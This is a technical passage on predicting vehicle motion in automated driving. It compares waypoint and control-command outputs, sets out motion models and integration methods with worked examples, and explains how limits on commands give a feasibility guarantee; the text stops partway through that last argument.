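# Predicting vehicle motion as control commands or as waypoints: feasibility, accuracy and safety assurance

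## Waypoints, control commands and the vehicle motion model

Trajectory prediction in automated driving means computing where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. A driving system uses it to forecast the motion of other road users and to plan the motion of the ego vehicle, the car it controls. Engineers traditionally built prediction and planning as separate modules, between a perception module that finds the objects around the car and a control module that operates the pedals and steering. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the move to a single network trained to turn sensor data into the ego vehicle's plan, often with forecasts of the surrounding traffic as an intermediate product.

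The same kinds of network can predict the motion of the ego vehicle and of other cars, but with different information. The ego vehicle's wheelbase and steering range are known, and its speed is measured directly. For another car, these must be estimated from cameras, radar or lidar, and the driver's intentions must be inferred, so forecasting models usually output several trajectories with a probability for each.

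A physically impossible prediction also causes different problems in forecasting and planning. If a forecast shows a neighbouring car pivoting on the spot, the ego vehicle may brake for a conflict that cannot happen, or fail to brake for a real one. If the plan requires the ego vehicle to pivot, the tracking controller (the software that steers, brakes and accelerates the car to follow a planned trajectory) can follow the plan only roughly, so the car drives a path that no software has checked for collisions.

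### One turn, written both ways

A network can express a trajectory as waypoints, which are future positions at stated times, with or without headings. It can instead output control commands, such as an acceleration and a curvature for each time step. Curvature is the change in heading per metre travelled, which is the inverse of the turning radius.

In this example, a car travels at a steady 5 m/s (18 km/h) and turns left for two seconds on a circle of 10 m radius. The origin is at the middle of its rear axle, with x pointing ahead and y to the left.

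| Time | Waypoint (x, y) | Heading | Command for the preceding half second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.47 m, 0.31 m | 14° | acceleration 0, curvature 0.1 per metre |
| 1.0 s | 4.79 m, 1.22 m | 29° | acceleration 0, curvature 0.1 per metre |
| 1.5 s | 6.82 m, 2.68 m | 43° | acceleration 0, curvature 0.1 per metre |
| 2.0 s | 8.41 m, 4.60 m | 57° | acceleration 0, curvature 0.1 per metre |

The commands describe the car's motion but not its position. To calculate positions, the software needs a starting state (position, heading and speed) and a motion model, a set of equations that give the vehicle's next state from its current state and a command. In a rollout, the software applies the model to the starting state and the first command, then to the resulting state and the second command, and so on through the list. The simplest motion model in common use is the unicycle model, which has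 a position, a heading and a speed and assumes that the vehicle moves only in the direction it points. The kinematic bicycle model replaces the two wheels on each axle with one, steers the front wheel and assumes that no tyre slips.

Yaw rate or lateral acceleration can replace curvature. The yaw rate, which is how fast the heading changes, is speed times curvature, here 0.5 radians per second. The lateral acceleration, which passengers feel in the turn, is speed squared times curvature, here 2.5 m/s².

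Researchers use these terms loosely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, distinguish between lists of waypoints, continuous profiles of speed and curvature, and direct controls (steering angle, throttle and brake). Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use "action-based" for networks that output throttle, steering and brake, and criticise recent benchmarks for accepting only waypoints. They propose a rollout, in which a motion model turns the commands into positions so that a command network can be evaluated on a waypoint benchmark.

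The format of a model's output does not show whether the network predicted waypoints or control commands. NVIDIA's model card *alpamayo 1 5 10b* lists the driving model's output as 64 waypoints at 10 Hz, but describes its internal representation of the trajectory as accelerations and curvatures under a unicycle model. An assessor therefore has to ask what the network predicts before any conversion.

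Some networks output an intermediate form, the change in position from one step to the next. *WALT* (2026), which describes a waypoint planner, notes that these increments must be accumulated over time to form a path, whereas waypoints give the geometry of the whole path at once. Commands must also be accumulated. But adding up increments is not a rollout in the sense used here, because an increment can point sideways.

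### Why some sequences of points cannot be driven

A car's wheels roll in the direction they point, so the car cannot move sideways without sliding. On flat ground it has three degrees of freedom (two coordinates and a heading), but the driver has only two inputs, speed and steering. In *13.1.2 Kinematics for Wheeled Systems*, a section of a robotics textbook, LaValle (2020) calls vehicles with fewer inputs than degrees of freedom underactuated, and points out that manoeuvring can often overcome the constraint. Manoeuvring takes time, however, so a car can parallel-park into a space two metres to its left but cannot get there within half a second. Whether a car can drive through a set of points therefore depends on their order and timing as well as their positions.

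The front wheels can turn only so far, so the car also has a minimum turning radius. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues trace the mathematics of this constraint to Dubins, who in 1957 characterised the shortest forward paths of limited curvature, and to Reeds and Shepp, who in 1990 allowed the car to reverse.

A network that outputs waypoints has neither restriction built in. It can output any coordinates, and training only makes impossible combinations less likely. Small position errors distort the path most at low speed. If a car moves at 0.5 m/s and the network predicts its position every 0.1 s, neighbouring waypoints are 5 cm apart. A waypoint placed 5 cm too far to the left then turns the line leading to it 45° off course, and the path implies a turning radius of less than 10 cm. At 10 m/s, the same error turns the line by only 3°. In both cases, a 5 cm error would count as minor under any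 accuracy score.

*Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) raises this sensitivity as an objection to reading headings off predicted positions. It adds that these headings are wrong in turns even when every position is right, because the centre of a turning car does not travel in the direction the body points. For a car with axles 2.8 m apart, whose centre follows a circle of 10 m radius, the two directions differ by 8°. If the car is 4.5 m long, an 8° heading error shifts its predicted front end about 0.3 m to the side, which matters to a planner trying to pass it.

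"Feasible" means within stated limits under a stated motion model. A rollout can guarantee feasibility in this sense because the model excludes sideways motion and the software can cap each command before applying it.

### Kinematic and dynamic models

The unicycle and kinematic bicycle models describe motion by geometry alone. Dynamic models also include forces, so they need the vehicle's mass, its yaw inertia (its resistance to a change in turning rate) and a model of tyre grip. In the simplest tyre model, the sideways force is proportional to the slip angle, which is the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels.

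The dynamic model includes more physics than the kinematic bicycle model, but it is not better in all conditions. Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues note in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design* that tyre models break down near standstill because the slip angle formula divides by speed, so they cannot be used in stop-and-go traffic. The kinematic bicycle model also needs only two parameters, the distances from the centre of mass to each axle.

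Kong and colleagues drove a Hyundai Azera around a winding test track at an average of 13.8 m/s, fed the recorded inputs into the kinematic and dynamic models, and compared the computed positions with the measured ones. With time steps of 0.1 s, the two models were almost equally accurate up to 0.4 s ahead. At 0.8 s, the kinematic model was off by 0.40 m on average and the dynamic model by 0.27 m. With steps of 0.2 s, the gap nearly closed, to 0.33 m against 0.31 m. The kinematic model ignores front-tyre slip, which makes real turns wider than its geometry implies, but longer time steps widen its computed turns and partly cancel this error. The same cancellation may not occur with another car or a longer horizon. The test reached only 0.8 s, while trajectory predictors commonly look several seconds ahead.

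The kinematic model loses accuracy as turns get harder. In a further test, a controller using the kinematic bicycle model followed a sine curve with a wavelength of 100 m and an amplitude of 4 m. Its average deviation from the path was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s. The path's geometry implies peak lateral accelerations of about 1.6 m/s² at the lower speed and 3.6 m/s² at the higher, which is brisk but well short of an emergency swerve. Feasibility under a kinematic model is therefore decent evidence about ordinary driving, but weak evidence about hard cornering or slippery roads.

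### How researchers score predictions

The usual measure is displacement error, the distance between predicted and recorded positions. Researchers either average it over all time steps (average displacement error, ADE) or take it at the last one (final displacement error, FDE); *CAMNet* (2025) gives both formulas. Suppose the car in the table made its turn and a forecaster had predicted that it would go straight on at 5 m/s. The four errors are 0.31, 1.24, 2.77 and 4.86 m, so the ADE is 2.30 m and the FDE is 4.86 m. *CAMNet* follows the common rule that a prediction should come within 2 m of the recorded position, and under that rule this forecast also counts as a miss.

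When a model outputs several trajectories, researchers often score only the best of them. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that this allows comparison between models that output one trajectory and models that output many. If a car turns, a forecaster that gave 95% probability to the straight path and 5% to the exact turn has an error of zero, although a planner relying on those probabilities would have planned for the car to go straight. *SHARP* (2026) reports these measures as the standard ones for forecasting benchmarks and includes a variant that adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gave to the best trajectory. In this example the penalty is 0.90. Scores from different forms of the measure are hard to compare, and the number of trajectories also matters because the best of six guesses is usually closer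 than a single guess.

Heading error is the angle between the predicted and recorded headings, which displacement error leaves out. For the straight-on forecast, it reaches 57° after two seconds. Neither measure tests whether a car could drive the trajectory, so Cui and colleagues also measured the share of infeasible trajectories. They count a trajectory as infeasible if its turning radius at any point falls below a threshold, about 3 m for a midsize sedan. Because the test covers only turning radius, a car rounding a 3 m circle at 10 m/s passes, even though its lateral acceleration would be 33 m/s², more than three times gravity and far beyond what any road tyre can provide. A report of "0% infeasible" should therefore state which limits were tested.

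All these tests are open-loop, meaning that they score predictions against a recording and the predictions do not affect what happens next. They are repeatable and need little computing. Guan and colleagues object that open-loop tests cannot measure recovery from the system's own mistakes, and that they penalise safe manoeuvres the recorded driver did not choose. A closed-loop test lets the system drive, usually in a simulator, and scores collisions, progress and comfort. It needs more computing, and a simulated world differs from the real one. The NAVSIM benchmark is a compromise that uses real sensor recordings in which the other traffic does not react to the ego vehicle. A model that only forecasts the motion of other vehicles does not drive, so testing it in closed loop requires a complete driving system around it.

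Closed-loop scores also depend on the tracking controller. In the baseline version of *PlanT 2.0* (2025), the network outputs eight waypoints at 4 Hz, and the controller sets its target speed from the distance between the third and fourth. For the car in the table, that distance is 1.25 m, covered in 0.25 s, so the target speed is 5 m/s. The spacing of the other six waypoints doesn't affect the target speed, so the network could predict it badly and the car would still drive at the right speed. A comparison between waypoints and commands has to hold the controller constant, or at least describe it.

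### From trackers to current driving models

The earliest forecasts already used control commands, but no neural network predicted them. A tracker, the software that follows each detected object over time, estimated a vehicle's state with a Kalman filter (a standard method for combining noisy measurements). It then projected that state forward, assuming that the driver would hold the current steering and acceleration. Cui and colleagues note that this works over short horizons but becomes less accurate over longer ones, because drivers change their steering and acceleration. Neural networks later learned to forecast from recordings, and most of them treated a vehicle as a point and output only positions, until Cui and colleagues built a kinematic model into the network's output layer in 2019. Neural networks that planned for the ego vehicle output commands first. ALVINN, an early network,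 and PilotNet in 2016 mapped camera images directly to steering. Later research moved to waypoints and trajectories, which software can check against road edges and other traffic before the car moves, and Guan and colleagues now describe trajectories as the dominant output.

Current models use both forms. *WALT* outputs waypoints. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) predicts accelerations and curvatures because training on raw positions proved sensitive to sensor noise, and *BADAS-3.0* (2026) and *CtrlWAM* (2026) use the same pair of commands with a unicycle model. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) uses path points to guide the steering and a sequence of discrete actions, added up over time, to set the speed. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) trained its prediction model both ways, on waypoints and on control commands.

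### The decisions, in order

An engineer considering control commands has to settle the following questions in roughly this order, because later answers depend on earlier ones. An assessor can ask the same questions about a finished system.

1. Which motion model fits the vehicle and the manoeuvres, and how long is a time step?
2. Which limits apply to acceleration, curvature and lateral acceleration, and does the software enforce them at every step?
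3. How does the network learn commands, when recordings mostly contain positions?
4. Do commands match waypoints in accuracy, on the same data, with the same measure and the same controller?
5. Where does the rollout fail, for instance when the starting speed is wrong or the vehicle slides?
6. Could the system keep its waypoints and gain feasibility by some other means, such as a correction after prediction?
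7. What does the guarantee contribute to the safety case, the structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is safe enough for a stated use?

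## Choosing a motion model and rolling commands out step by step

The motion model determines which paths a predictor can represent and what information the software needs about each vehicle. The common models share much of their mathematics and differ mainly in the command that turns the vehicle and in the point on the vehicle whose position they compute.

### The example car and its lateral commands

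The worked examples from here on all use the same car, which has a wheelbase (the distance between the axles) of 2.9 m. Its curvature limit is 0.2 per metre, which means a turning radius of at least 5 m, and its lateral acceleration limit is 4 m/s².

If no tyre slips, two lines of arithmetic convert between curvature, front-wheel steering angle, yaw rate and lateral acceleration:

yaw rate = speed × curvature = speed × tan(steering angle) / wheelbase

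lateral acceleration = speed × yaw rate = speed² × curvature

These relations hold exactly at the middle of the rear axle. For the example car, a curvature of 0.04 per metre (a 25 m radius) always needs a steering angle of 6.6°, but the other two quantities depend on speed.

| Speed | Yaw rate | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.08 rad/s | 0.16 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 0.20 rad/s | 1.0 m/s² |
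| 10 m/s | 0.40 rad/s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 0.60 rad/s | 9.0 m/s² |

Converting yaw rate or lateral acceleration to curvature causes problems at low speed, because the software divides yaw rate by the speed and lateral acceleration by the speed squared. A yaw rate of 0.4 rad/s is within the limits at 10 m/s, but at 1 m/s it means a curvature of 0.4 per metre, twice the car's maximum. A lateral acceleration of 1 m/s², which is gentle at city speeds, means a curvature of 1 per metre at 1 m/s. Curvature and steering angle commands don't have this problem, so they are safer for a car that stops and starts. Using curvature also doesn't require knowing the wheelbase.

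### Unicycle and bicycle models

In the equations below, x and y are the position in metres, θ is the heading in radians, v the speed, a the acceleration, κ the curvature, ω the yaw rate, δ the steering angle and L the wheelbase. The notation dx/dt means the rate at which x changes over time.

The unicycle model moves a point in the direction it faces:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = ω,  dv/dt = a

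The commands are a and ω. No vehicle dimension appears in the equations, so the software needs only the starting position, heading and speed. However, the equations allow a nonzero ω when the vehicle is stationary, so a unicycle rollout with yaw-rate commands can make the car pivot on the spot unless the software also limits the yaw rate according to speed. If the network outputs curvature instead, the third equation becomes dθ/dt = vκ, and a stationary car cannot turn. *Alpamayo-R1* uses the curvature version.

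The kinematic bicycle model, written for the middle of the rear axle, changes only the turning equation:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = v tan(δ) / L,  dv/dt = a

Since tan(δ) / L is the curvature, this model produces the same paths as the unicycle model with curvature commands. The steering system can act directly on this model's command, but the software must know the wheelbase. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses the rear axle as the reference point because its wheels do not steer. Without slip, the axle's midpoint can move only along the heading, so the model needs no further angle to describe the direction of motion.

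Many systems track a different point. Kong and colleagues' equations describe the centre of mass, and Cui and colleagues use the centre of the tracked vehicle's bounding box. In a turn, such a point travels at an angle β to the heading, and the model becomes:

tan β = (b / L) tan δ

dx/dt = v cos(θ + β),  dy/dt = v sin(θ + β),  dθ/dt = (v / b) sin β,  dv/dt = a

Here b is the distance from the chosen point to the rear axle, and v is the speed of that point. Papers often call β the slip angle, although no tyre slips in this model. For the example car with b = 1.45 m, β is 3.3° at a curvature of 0.04 per metre and 16.2° at the limit of 0.2 per metre. In the tightest turn, the centre moves about 4% faster than the rear axle because it follows a larger circle.

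This version needs two lengths, which the manufacturer knows for the ego vehicle but a tracker has to estimate for other cars. Cui and colleagues estimate them from the tracked state and suggest that a network could learn them instead. Alternatively, software can roll out the position of the rear axle and then convert it to the centre, which lies b metres ahead along the heading, at (x + b cos θ, y + b sin θ). Skipping the conversion causes noticeable errors. In the half-second turn worked through below, the rear axle moves 0.45 m to the left and the centre 0.72 m.

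### Constant turn rate and acceleration

Trackers often use a model called constant turn rate and acceleration (CTRA). It uses the unicycle equations but keeps one acceleration and one yaw rate for the whole forecast. The position at any later time t then has a closed formula, with the subscript 0 marking starting values:

v = v₀ + at,  θ = θ₀ + ωt

x = x₀ + (v sin θ − v₀ sin θ₀) / ω + a (cos θ − cos θ₀) / ω²

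y = y₀ − (v cos θ − v₀ cos θ₀) / ω + a (sin θ − sin θ₀) / ω²

When ω is close to zero, the software must switch to the straight-line formula, in which the car covers v₀t + at²/2 along its heading. The model needs no vehicle dimensions, but it needs the current acceleration and yaw rate, which are noisy when a tracker estimates them from outside the car.

CTRA predicts an unrealistically tight turn when a car brakes in a bend. If the example car enters a turn at 10 m/s with a yaw rate of 0.4 rad/s and brakes at 2 m/s², its speed falls to 2 m/s after four seconds while the yaw rate stays the same, so the curvature rises from 0.04 to 0.2 per metre, which is the limit. Half a second later the curvature is 0.4 per metre, and just before the car stops it is turning almost on the spot. A driver who holds the steering wheel still would keep the curvature constant, so constant curvature is the better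 assumption for a car slowing down in a bend.

Holding commands fixed also limits the trajectories a network can predict. Cui and colleagues put CTRA at the output of a forecasting network and found an average position error of 4.61 m at six seconds, compared with 4.21 m for the bicycle model. They suggest CTRA may be too constrained for complex manoeuvres.

### Curvature-continuous models

The unicycle and bicycle models allow the curvature to jump between steps, as if the driver could turn the front wheels instantly. A clothoid is a curve whose curvature changes in proportion to the distance travelled, which is what happens when a driver turns the steering wheel steadily at constant speed, as long as the angles are small. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues use clothoids in one of their two motion models. With s for the distance travelled and σ for the sharpness, which is the curvature gained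 per metre, the equations are:

dx/ds = cos θ,  dy/ds = sin θ,  dθ/ds = κ,  dκ/ds = σ

The commands are the acceleration and σ. At each step, the software uses the speed and acceleration to compute the distance covered, then advances the four equations over that distance.

The model does not use the wheelbase, but it does need the starting curvature, which has to be measured or estimated. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues normally set it to zero and acknowledge that this may work poorly when the car is already turning. Suppose the example car starts at 10 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and reaches a curvature of 0.04 per metre after half a second. It ends 0.15 m to the left if the curvature builds up steadily from zero, but 0.45 m to the left if the curvature was 0.04 from the start. The headings also differ by 5°, so the two paths keep separating afterwards.

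A bicycle model can also avoid steering jumps if the network commands the steering rate, so that the steering angle becomes part of the state. Rothenhäusler and colleagues do this in their simulator. This is more realistic, but each command affects the position less directly, because a change in steering rate first alters the steering angle, then the heading, and then the position.

### One half-second step

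The example car starts with its reference point, the middle of the rear axle, at the origin. It is heading along x at 10 m/s, and the command for the next half second is an acceleration of −2 m/s² with a curvature of 0.04 per metre.

The new speed is 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9 m/s. The distance covered is 10 × 0.5 − ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 4.75 m. Multiplying this distance by the curvature gives a heading change of 0.19 radians, or 10.9°. Finding the new position requires integration, which means adding up the velocity over the step while its direction changes. Software does this in several ways.

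Simple Euler integration uses the velocity at the start of the step for the whole step, so the car moves 10 × 0.5 = 5 m straight ahead and ends at (5.00, 0.00) m. The turn changes only the heading during this step and doesn't affect the position until the next one.

The averaged-velocity update uses the mean of the velocities at the start and end of the step. The velocity is (10, 0) m/s at the start and 9 m/s in the new direction, or (8.84, 1.70) m/s, at the end. The mean is (9.42, 0.85) m/s, which gives a displacement of (4.71, 0.42) m over half a second.

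The exact answer is also easy to compute here. With constant curvature, the car drives along a circular arc, and the end of the arc depends only on its length and curvature:

new x = x + (sin θ′ − sin θ) / κ,  new y = y + (cos θ − cos θ′) / κ

where θ′ is the new heading. The result is (4.72, 0.45) m. Because these formulas divide by curvature, they fail on straight roads. An equivalent form avoids this. If h is half the heading change, the car ends up at a distance of 4.75 × sin(h) / h from its start, in the direction θ + h, and the software replaces sin(h) / h with 1 when h is near zero. "Exact" here means exact for the motion model, since a real car may do something else.

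Fourth-order Runge–Kutta integration (RK4) suits models that have no such formula. It calculates the velocity once at the start of the step, twice at the middle and once at the end, and averages the four with weights 1, 2, 2 and 1. In this step, the forward velocities are 10, 9.45, 9.46 and 8.84 m/s. Their weighted mean is 9.44 m/s, so the vehicle moves 4.72 m forward. The sideways velocities are 0, 0.95, 0.90 and 1.70 m/s, so it moves 0.45 m sideways. The result differs from the exact arc by less than 0.1 mm.

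### Rolling out four steps

The table extends the calculation to four steps. The car brakes into a left turn, tightens it and then accelerates out. The lateral acceleration peaks at 4.0 m/s² at the start.

| Time | Command for the preceding half second (a, κ) | Speed | Heading | Exact arc | Averaged velocity | Simple Euler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | −2 m/s², 0.04 per m | 9.0 m/s | 10.9° | (4.72, 0.45) | (4.71, 0.42) | (5.00, 0.00) |
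| 1.0 s | −2 m/s², 0.04 per m | 8.0 m/s | 20.6° | (8.81, 1.60) | (8.79, 1.55) | (9.41, 0.89) |
| 1.5 s | 0 m/s², 0.06 per m | 8.0 m/s | 34.4° | (12.35, 3.45) | (12.31, 3.39) | (13.12, 2.38) |
| 2.0 s | +1 m/s², 0.02 per m | 8.5 m/s | 39.1° | (15.65, 5.91) | (15.61, 5.86) | (16.38, 4.70) |

After two seconds, the averaged-velocity update is 7 cm from the exact position and simple Euler is 1.41 m from it. The heading column applies to the exact and averaged-velocity rollouts. Simple Euler ends at a heading of 40.1° because it also uses each step's starting speed to calculate the heading change.

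The lateral acceleration changes within a step whenever the speed does. In the first step, it falls from 4.0 to 3.24 m/s². The formula of Rothenhäusler and colleagues uses the product of the old and new speeds, which would give 3.6 m/s². An assessor checking a lateral acceleration limit needs to know which of these values the software compares with the limit.

If a car stops partway through a time step, the software should set its final speed to zero and calculate the distance travelled as v²/(2 × braking rate), where v is the speed at the start of the step. For example, a car moving at 0.8 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² stops after 0.4 s, having covered 0.16 m. Over a 0.5 s step, the plain speed update gives −0.2 m/s, so the predicted car starts to reverse. Resetting the speed to zero prevents this, but the averaged-velocity update then gives a distance of 0.20 m instead of 0.16 m.

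### Integration errors and step length

Simple Euler drifts because it moves the vehicle along its old heading for the whole step. At constant speed and curvature, the true path is a circular arc, and the straight line from one waypoint to the next points halfway between the old and new headings. Simple Euler therefore rotates the whole path outwards by half the heading change per step. At 10 m/s, a curvature of 0.04 and steps of 0.5 s, this rotation is 0.1 radians, or almost 6°. The averaged-velocity update gets the direction right but makes each step slightly too short.

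A common variant, the semi-implicit Euler update, computes the new speed and heading first, then moves the car with them. This rotates the path inwards by as much as simple Euler rotates it outwards. For the first step in the table, it gives (4.43, 0.81) m, and after four steps it is 1.29 m from the exact position. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues use this update for their bicycle model and call it Euler. *Alpamayo-R1* also calls its averaged-velocity update an Euler discretisation. The name used in a paper therefore does not indicate the size or even the direction of the error. An assessor can identify the method by entering the half-second command above and comparing the output with the positions given here for each method.

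Shorter steps reduce these errors at different rates. The next table shows how far the computed position is from the exact one after the same half second of braking and turning, using one step or five.

| Method | One step of 0.5 s | Five steps of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Euler | 0.53 m | 0.10 m |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.46 m | 0.10 m |
| Averaged velocity | 0.03 m | 0.001 m |
| RK4 | below 0.0001 m | below 0.0001 m |

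Making the steps five times shorter cuts both Euler errors about fivefold and the averaged-velocity error about 25-fold. Even at 0.1 s, simple Euler is a poor choice for long forecasts. If the example car holds 10 m/s and a curvature of 0.04 for six seconds, it ends up about 47 m from its starting point, measured in a straight line, and simple Euler misplaces it by 0.9 m. Cui and colleagues use simple Euler with steps of 0.1 s and horizons of up to six seconds. Because training compares the resulting positions with recordings, their network can learn commands that offset the error, but those commands then no longer match what the driver did.

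The software can shorten the integration steps without the network outputting commands more often, by holding each command and dividing the interval. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues do this when they integrate their clothoid model in five substeps per half second. They compared integrators on recorded driving and found only marginal differences at steps of 0.1 and 0.2 s. At 0.5 s, RK4 was more accurate than Euler for both of their motion models, and the difference grew with the horizon.

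More accurate integration does not always improve driving scores. Replacing Euler with RK4 in one network with a bicycle model raised its score on NAVSIM's harder test from 22.3 to 27.3, but lowered its score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator, from 66.2 to 62.8. The effects of training and of the tracking controller may outweigh a few decimetres of integration error, or the integration errors may partly cancel other errors.

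This cancellation depends on the integration method. Longer steps helped Kong and colleagues' model because simple Euler widens turns, as tyre slip does. Semi-implicit Euler would have tightened the predicted turns and increased the error. An engineer should integrate accurately and correct for tyre slip separately, because a correction that comes from the step length changes with it.

The motion that a sequence of commands produces also depends on the integration method. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues say that users can switch from Euler to RK4 without retraining. The software will run, but at half-second steps the two methods give positions 1.3 m apart for the same four commands in the rollout above. Anyone who switches should at least measure the accuracy again.

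When curvature is constant within each step, the exact arc is the best default because it takes little more computation than Euler and has no integration error. The averaged-velocity update is adequate at 0.1 s steps, with an error of less than a centimetre in a 6.4-second rollout at 10 m/s and a curvature of 0.04. RK4 is useful for clothoids, steering-rate commands and dynamic models.

### How far the kinematic bicycle model tracks a real car

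Accurate integration only ensures that the software computes the model correctly. Whether the model matches the car depends mostly on how much force the tyres must produce, and lateral acceleration is the best single measure of that.

The kinematic bicycle model closely matches the car's motion at low speed. Kong and colleagues used a controller based on the model to drive their Hyundai through a right turn at 0 to 6 m/s, including stops. The car deviated from the path by 0.03 m on average and 0.15 m at most. On the winding track, the average deviation was 0.26 m at a mean speed of 10.8 m/s and 0.58 m at 15.4 m/s. Kong and colleagues attribute the difference to greater lateral acceleration, which makes the tyres slip more. Speed alone does not explain it, because the model's predictions stayed accurate on straight stretches at both speeds.

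These tracking errors reflect the controller as well as the model, and the controller replanned every 0.1 s, which kept the model's errors from accumulating. A predictor that looks several seconds ahead gets no such corrections. In the test without a controller, the kinematic model's errors also varied more. At 0.8 s, with 0.1 s steps, their standard deviation was 0.19 m, compared with 0.06 m for the dynamic model. The position measurements were themselves imprecise, with a standard deviation of 2 cm or 40 cm depending on satellite reception. The larger figure equals the kinematic model's average error at 0.8 s.

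Kong and colleagues did not specify the lateral acceleration at which the model stops being usable. In *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) state, based on their earlier work, that lateral acceleration should stay below 0.5 μg, where μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the tyres grip the road, and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s².

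They derived it by comparing steering angles. According to the bicycle geometry, a curve of a given radius needs the same steering angle at any speed. They simulated a more detailed vehicle, with nine degrees of freedom, separate wheels, body roll and tyre slip, and found the angle it needed at different speeds and curve radii. The simple model is valid as long as the two angles agree.

The threshold is 4.9 m/s² with μ = 1 and 1.5 m/s² with μ = 0.3, roughly the grip of packed snow. The example car's limit of 4 m/s² stays below the threshold only if μ is at least 0.82, so it suits a dry road but is too high for many wet ones. On the 25 m radius of the worked step, the car stays within the threshold at speeds up to 11 m/s with μ = 1 and 6 m/s with μ = 0.3.

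The 0.5 μg threshold comes from a simulated vehicle in steady curves, so it does not cover a sudden swerve or hard braking in a turn, when the tyres have to share their grip between braking and turning. Errors can also be large below the threshold. Kong and colleagues' faster sine-curve test peaked at about 3.6 m/s², below the dry-road threshold, yet the car was more than a metre off its path on average, although the controller may account for part of that. An engineer should treat 0.5 μg as an upper bound and measure the errors on the actual vehicle from about 3 m/s² upwards.

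According to *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017), planners that rely on the kinematic model near the limits of grip either produce plans that the car cannot drive or use safety margins so large that it drives overcautiously. A dynamic bicycle model with linear tyres is more accurate below 0.5 g but does not extend the usable range much beyond that. Polack and colleagues cite research that limits such a model to 0.5 g on normal roads, the same as their own limit for the kinematic model at μ = 1.

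Newer tests show the same weakness on loose ground. Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains*, drove a one-fifth-scale off-road vehicle around figures of eight. One controller used a dynamic bicycle model calibrated for the terrain. On the road, the vehicle's average distance from the path with this controller was 0.01 m at 2 m/s, 0.03 m at 4 m/s and 0.56 m at 6 m/s. On wet, sloping grass, it was 0.16 m at 4 m/s and 1.36 m at 6 m/s.

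A neural network that predicted the vehicle's motion from its last five seconds of driving cut the errors at 6 m/s to 0.11 m on the road and 0.63 m on the grass. These speeds do not apply to a full-size car, but a calibrated model of one can probably also be very accurate until the tyres start to slide, so tests at moderate speeds reveal little about its accuracy at the limit of grip. A learned motion model can predict sliding better, but it has no built-in rule against sideways or otherwise impossible motion, so it does not provide the guarantee of feasible motion that is the reason for using a rollout.

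### Matching the model to the vehicle and the task

For another car on the road, a unicycle model with curvature commands is the simplest choice because it does not need the wheelbase, which the observer does not know. The centre-based bicycle model makes sense if the tracker estimates vehicle dimensions well and reports box centres. The ego vehicle's dimensions are known, so its model depends mainly on what the tracking controller accepts. None of the models in the table covers a lorry with a trailer, which needs at least one more variable for the angle between the two parts.

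| Model | Commands | What the software must know, besides position, heading and speed | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle with curvature | acceleration, curvature | nothing | other cars; ego plans that a separate controller tracks | steering can jump between steps |
| Unicycle with yaw rate | acceleration, yaw rate | nothing | small robots that can pivot | lets a stationary car turn |
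| Bicycle, rear axle | acceleration, steering angle or steering rate | wheelbase; also current steering angle for steering-rate commands | ego vehicle in ordinary driving | loses accuracy as lateral acceleration rises |
| Bicycle, centre | acceleration, steering angle | wheelbase, distance from centre to rear axle | other cars whose box centre and size a tracker reports | two lengths to estimate |
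| Constant turn rate and acceleration | one acceleration and one yaw rate for the whole forecast | current acceleration and yaw rate | trackers and very short forecasts | turns tighten unrealistically under braking |
| Clothoid | acceleration, sharpness | current curvature | smooth ego plans, especially with long steps | errors if the starting curvature is wrong |
| Dynamic bicycle | acceleration, steering angle | axle distances, mass, yaw inertia, tyre stiffness, sideways speed and yaw rate | ego vehicle in brisk cornering | breaks down near standstill and when tyres slide |
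| Learned motion model | those in its training data | recent states and commands | off-road or slippery driving with a known vehicle | no feasibility guarantee |

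## Setting limits on the commands so that feasibility is guaranteed

Without limits on the commands, a rollout guarantees only that the trajectory is consistent with the motion model. If a network outputs a curvature of 2 per metre, the unicycle model produces a circle with a radius of half a metre. This trajectory contains no sideways motion, but no car could turn that tightly. The software must therefore also limit the commands, and recompute those limits at every step, because the range of commands a car can carry out changes with its speed.

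### The guarantee and its proof

A state is valid if it satisfies every stated limit on states, for instance that the speed is not negative. The allowed set of a valid state contains all commands that keep the vehicle within the stated limits throughout the next time step and bring it to another valid state. The guarantee is then:

*If the starting state is valid, and every command belongs to the allowed set of the state in which its step begins, then every state in the rollout is valid and the whole trajectory obeys the motion model and the stated limits.*

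The proof is by induction. The starting state is valid by assumption. Suppose the state after k steps is valid. The next command belongs to that state's allowed set, so the vehicle stays within the limits during the step and is in a valid state after k + 1 steps. The vehicle therefore stays within the limits for the whole trajectory. The trajectory also follows the motion model, because the software uses that model to compute every state.

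The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definition of the allowed set, but software can fail to meet that definition in two ways. One is to compute the limits only once, from the starting state. Suppose the example car starts at 5 m/s, where a lateral acceleration limit of 4 m/s² permits a curvature of up to 0.16 per metre, and then accelerates to 17 m/s. At that speed, the old curvature limit would allow a lateral acceleration of 46 m/s².

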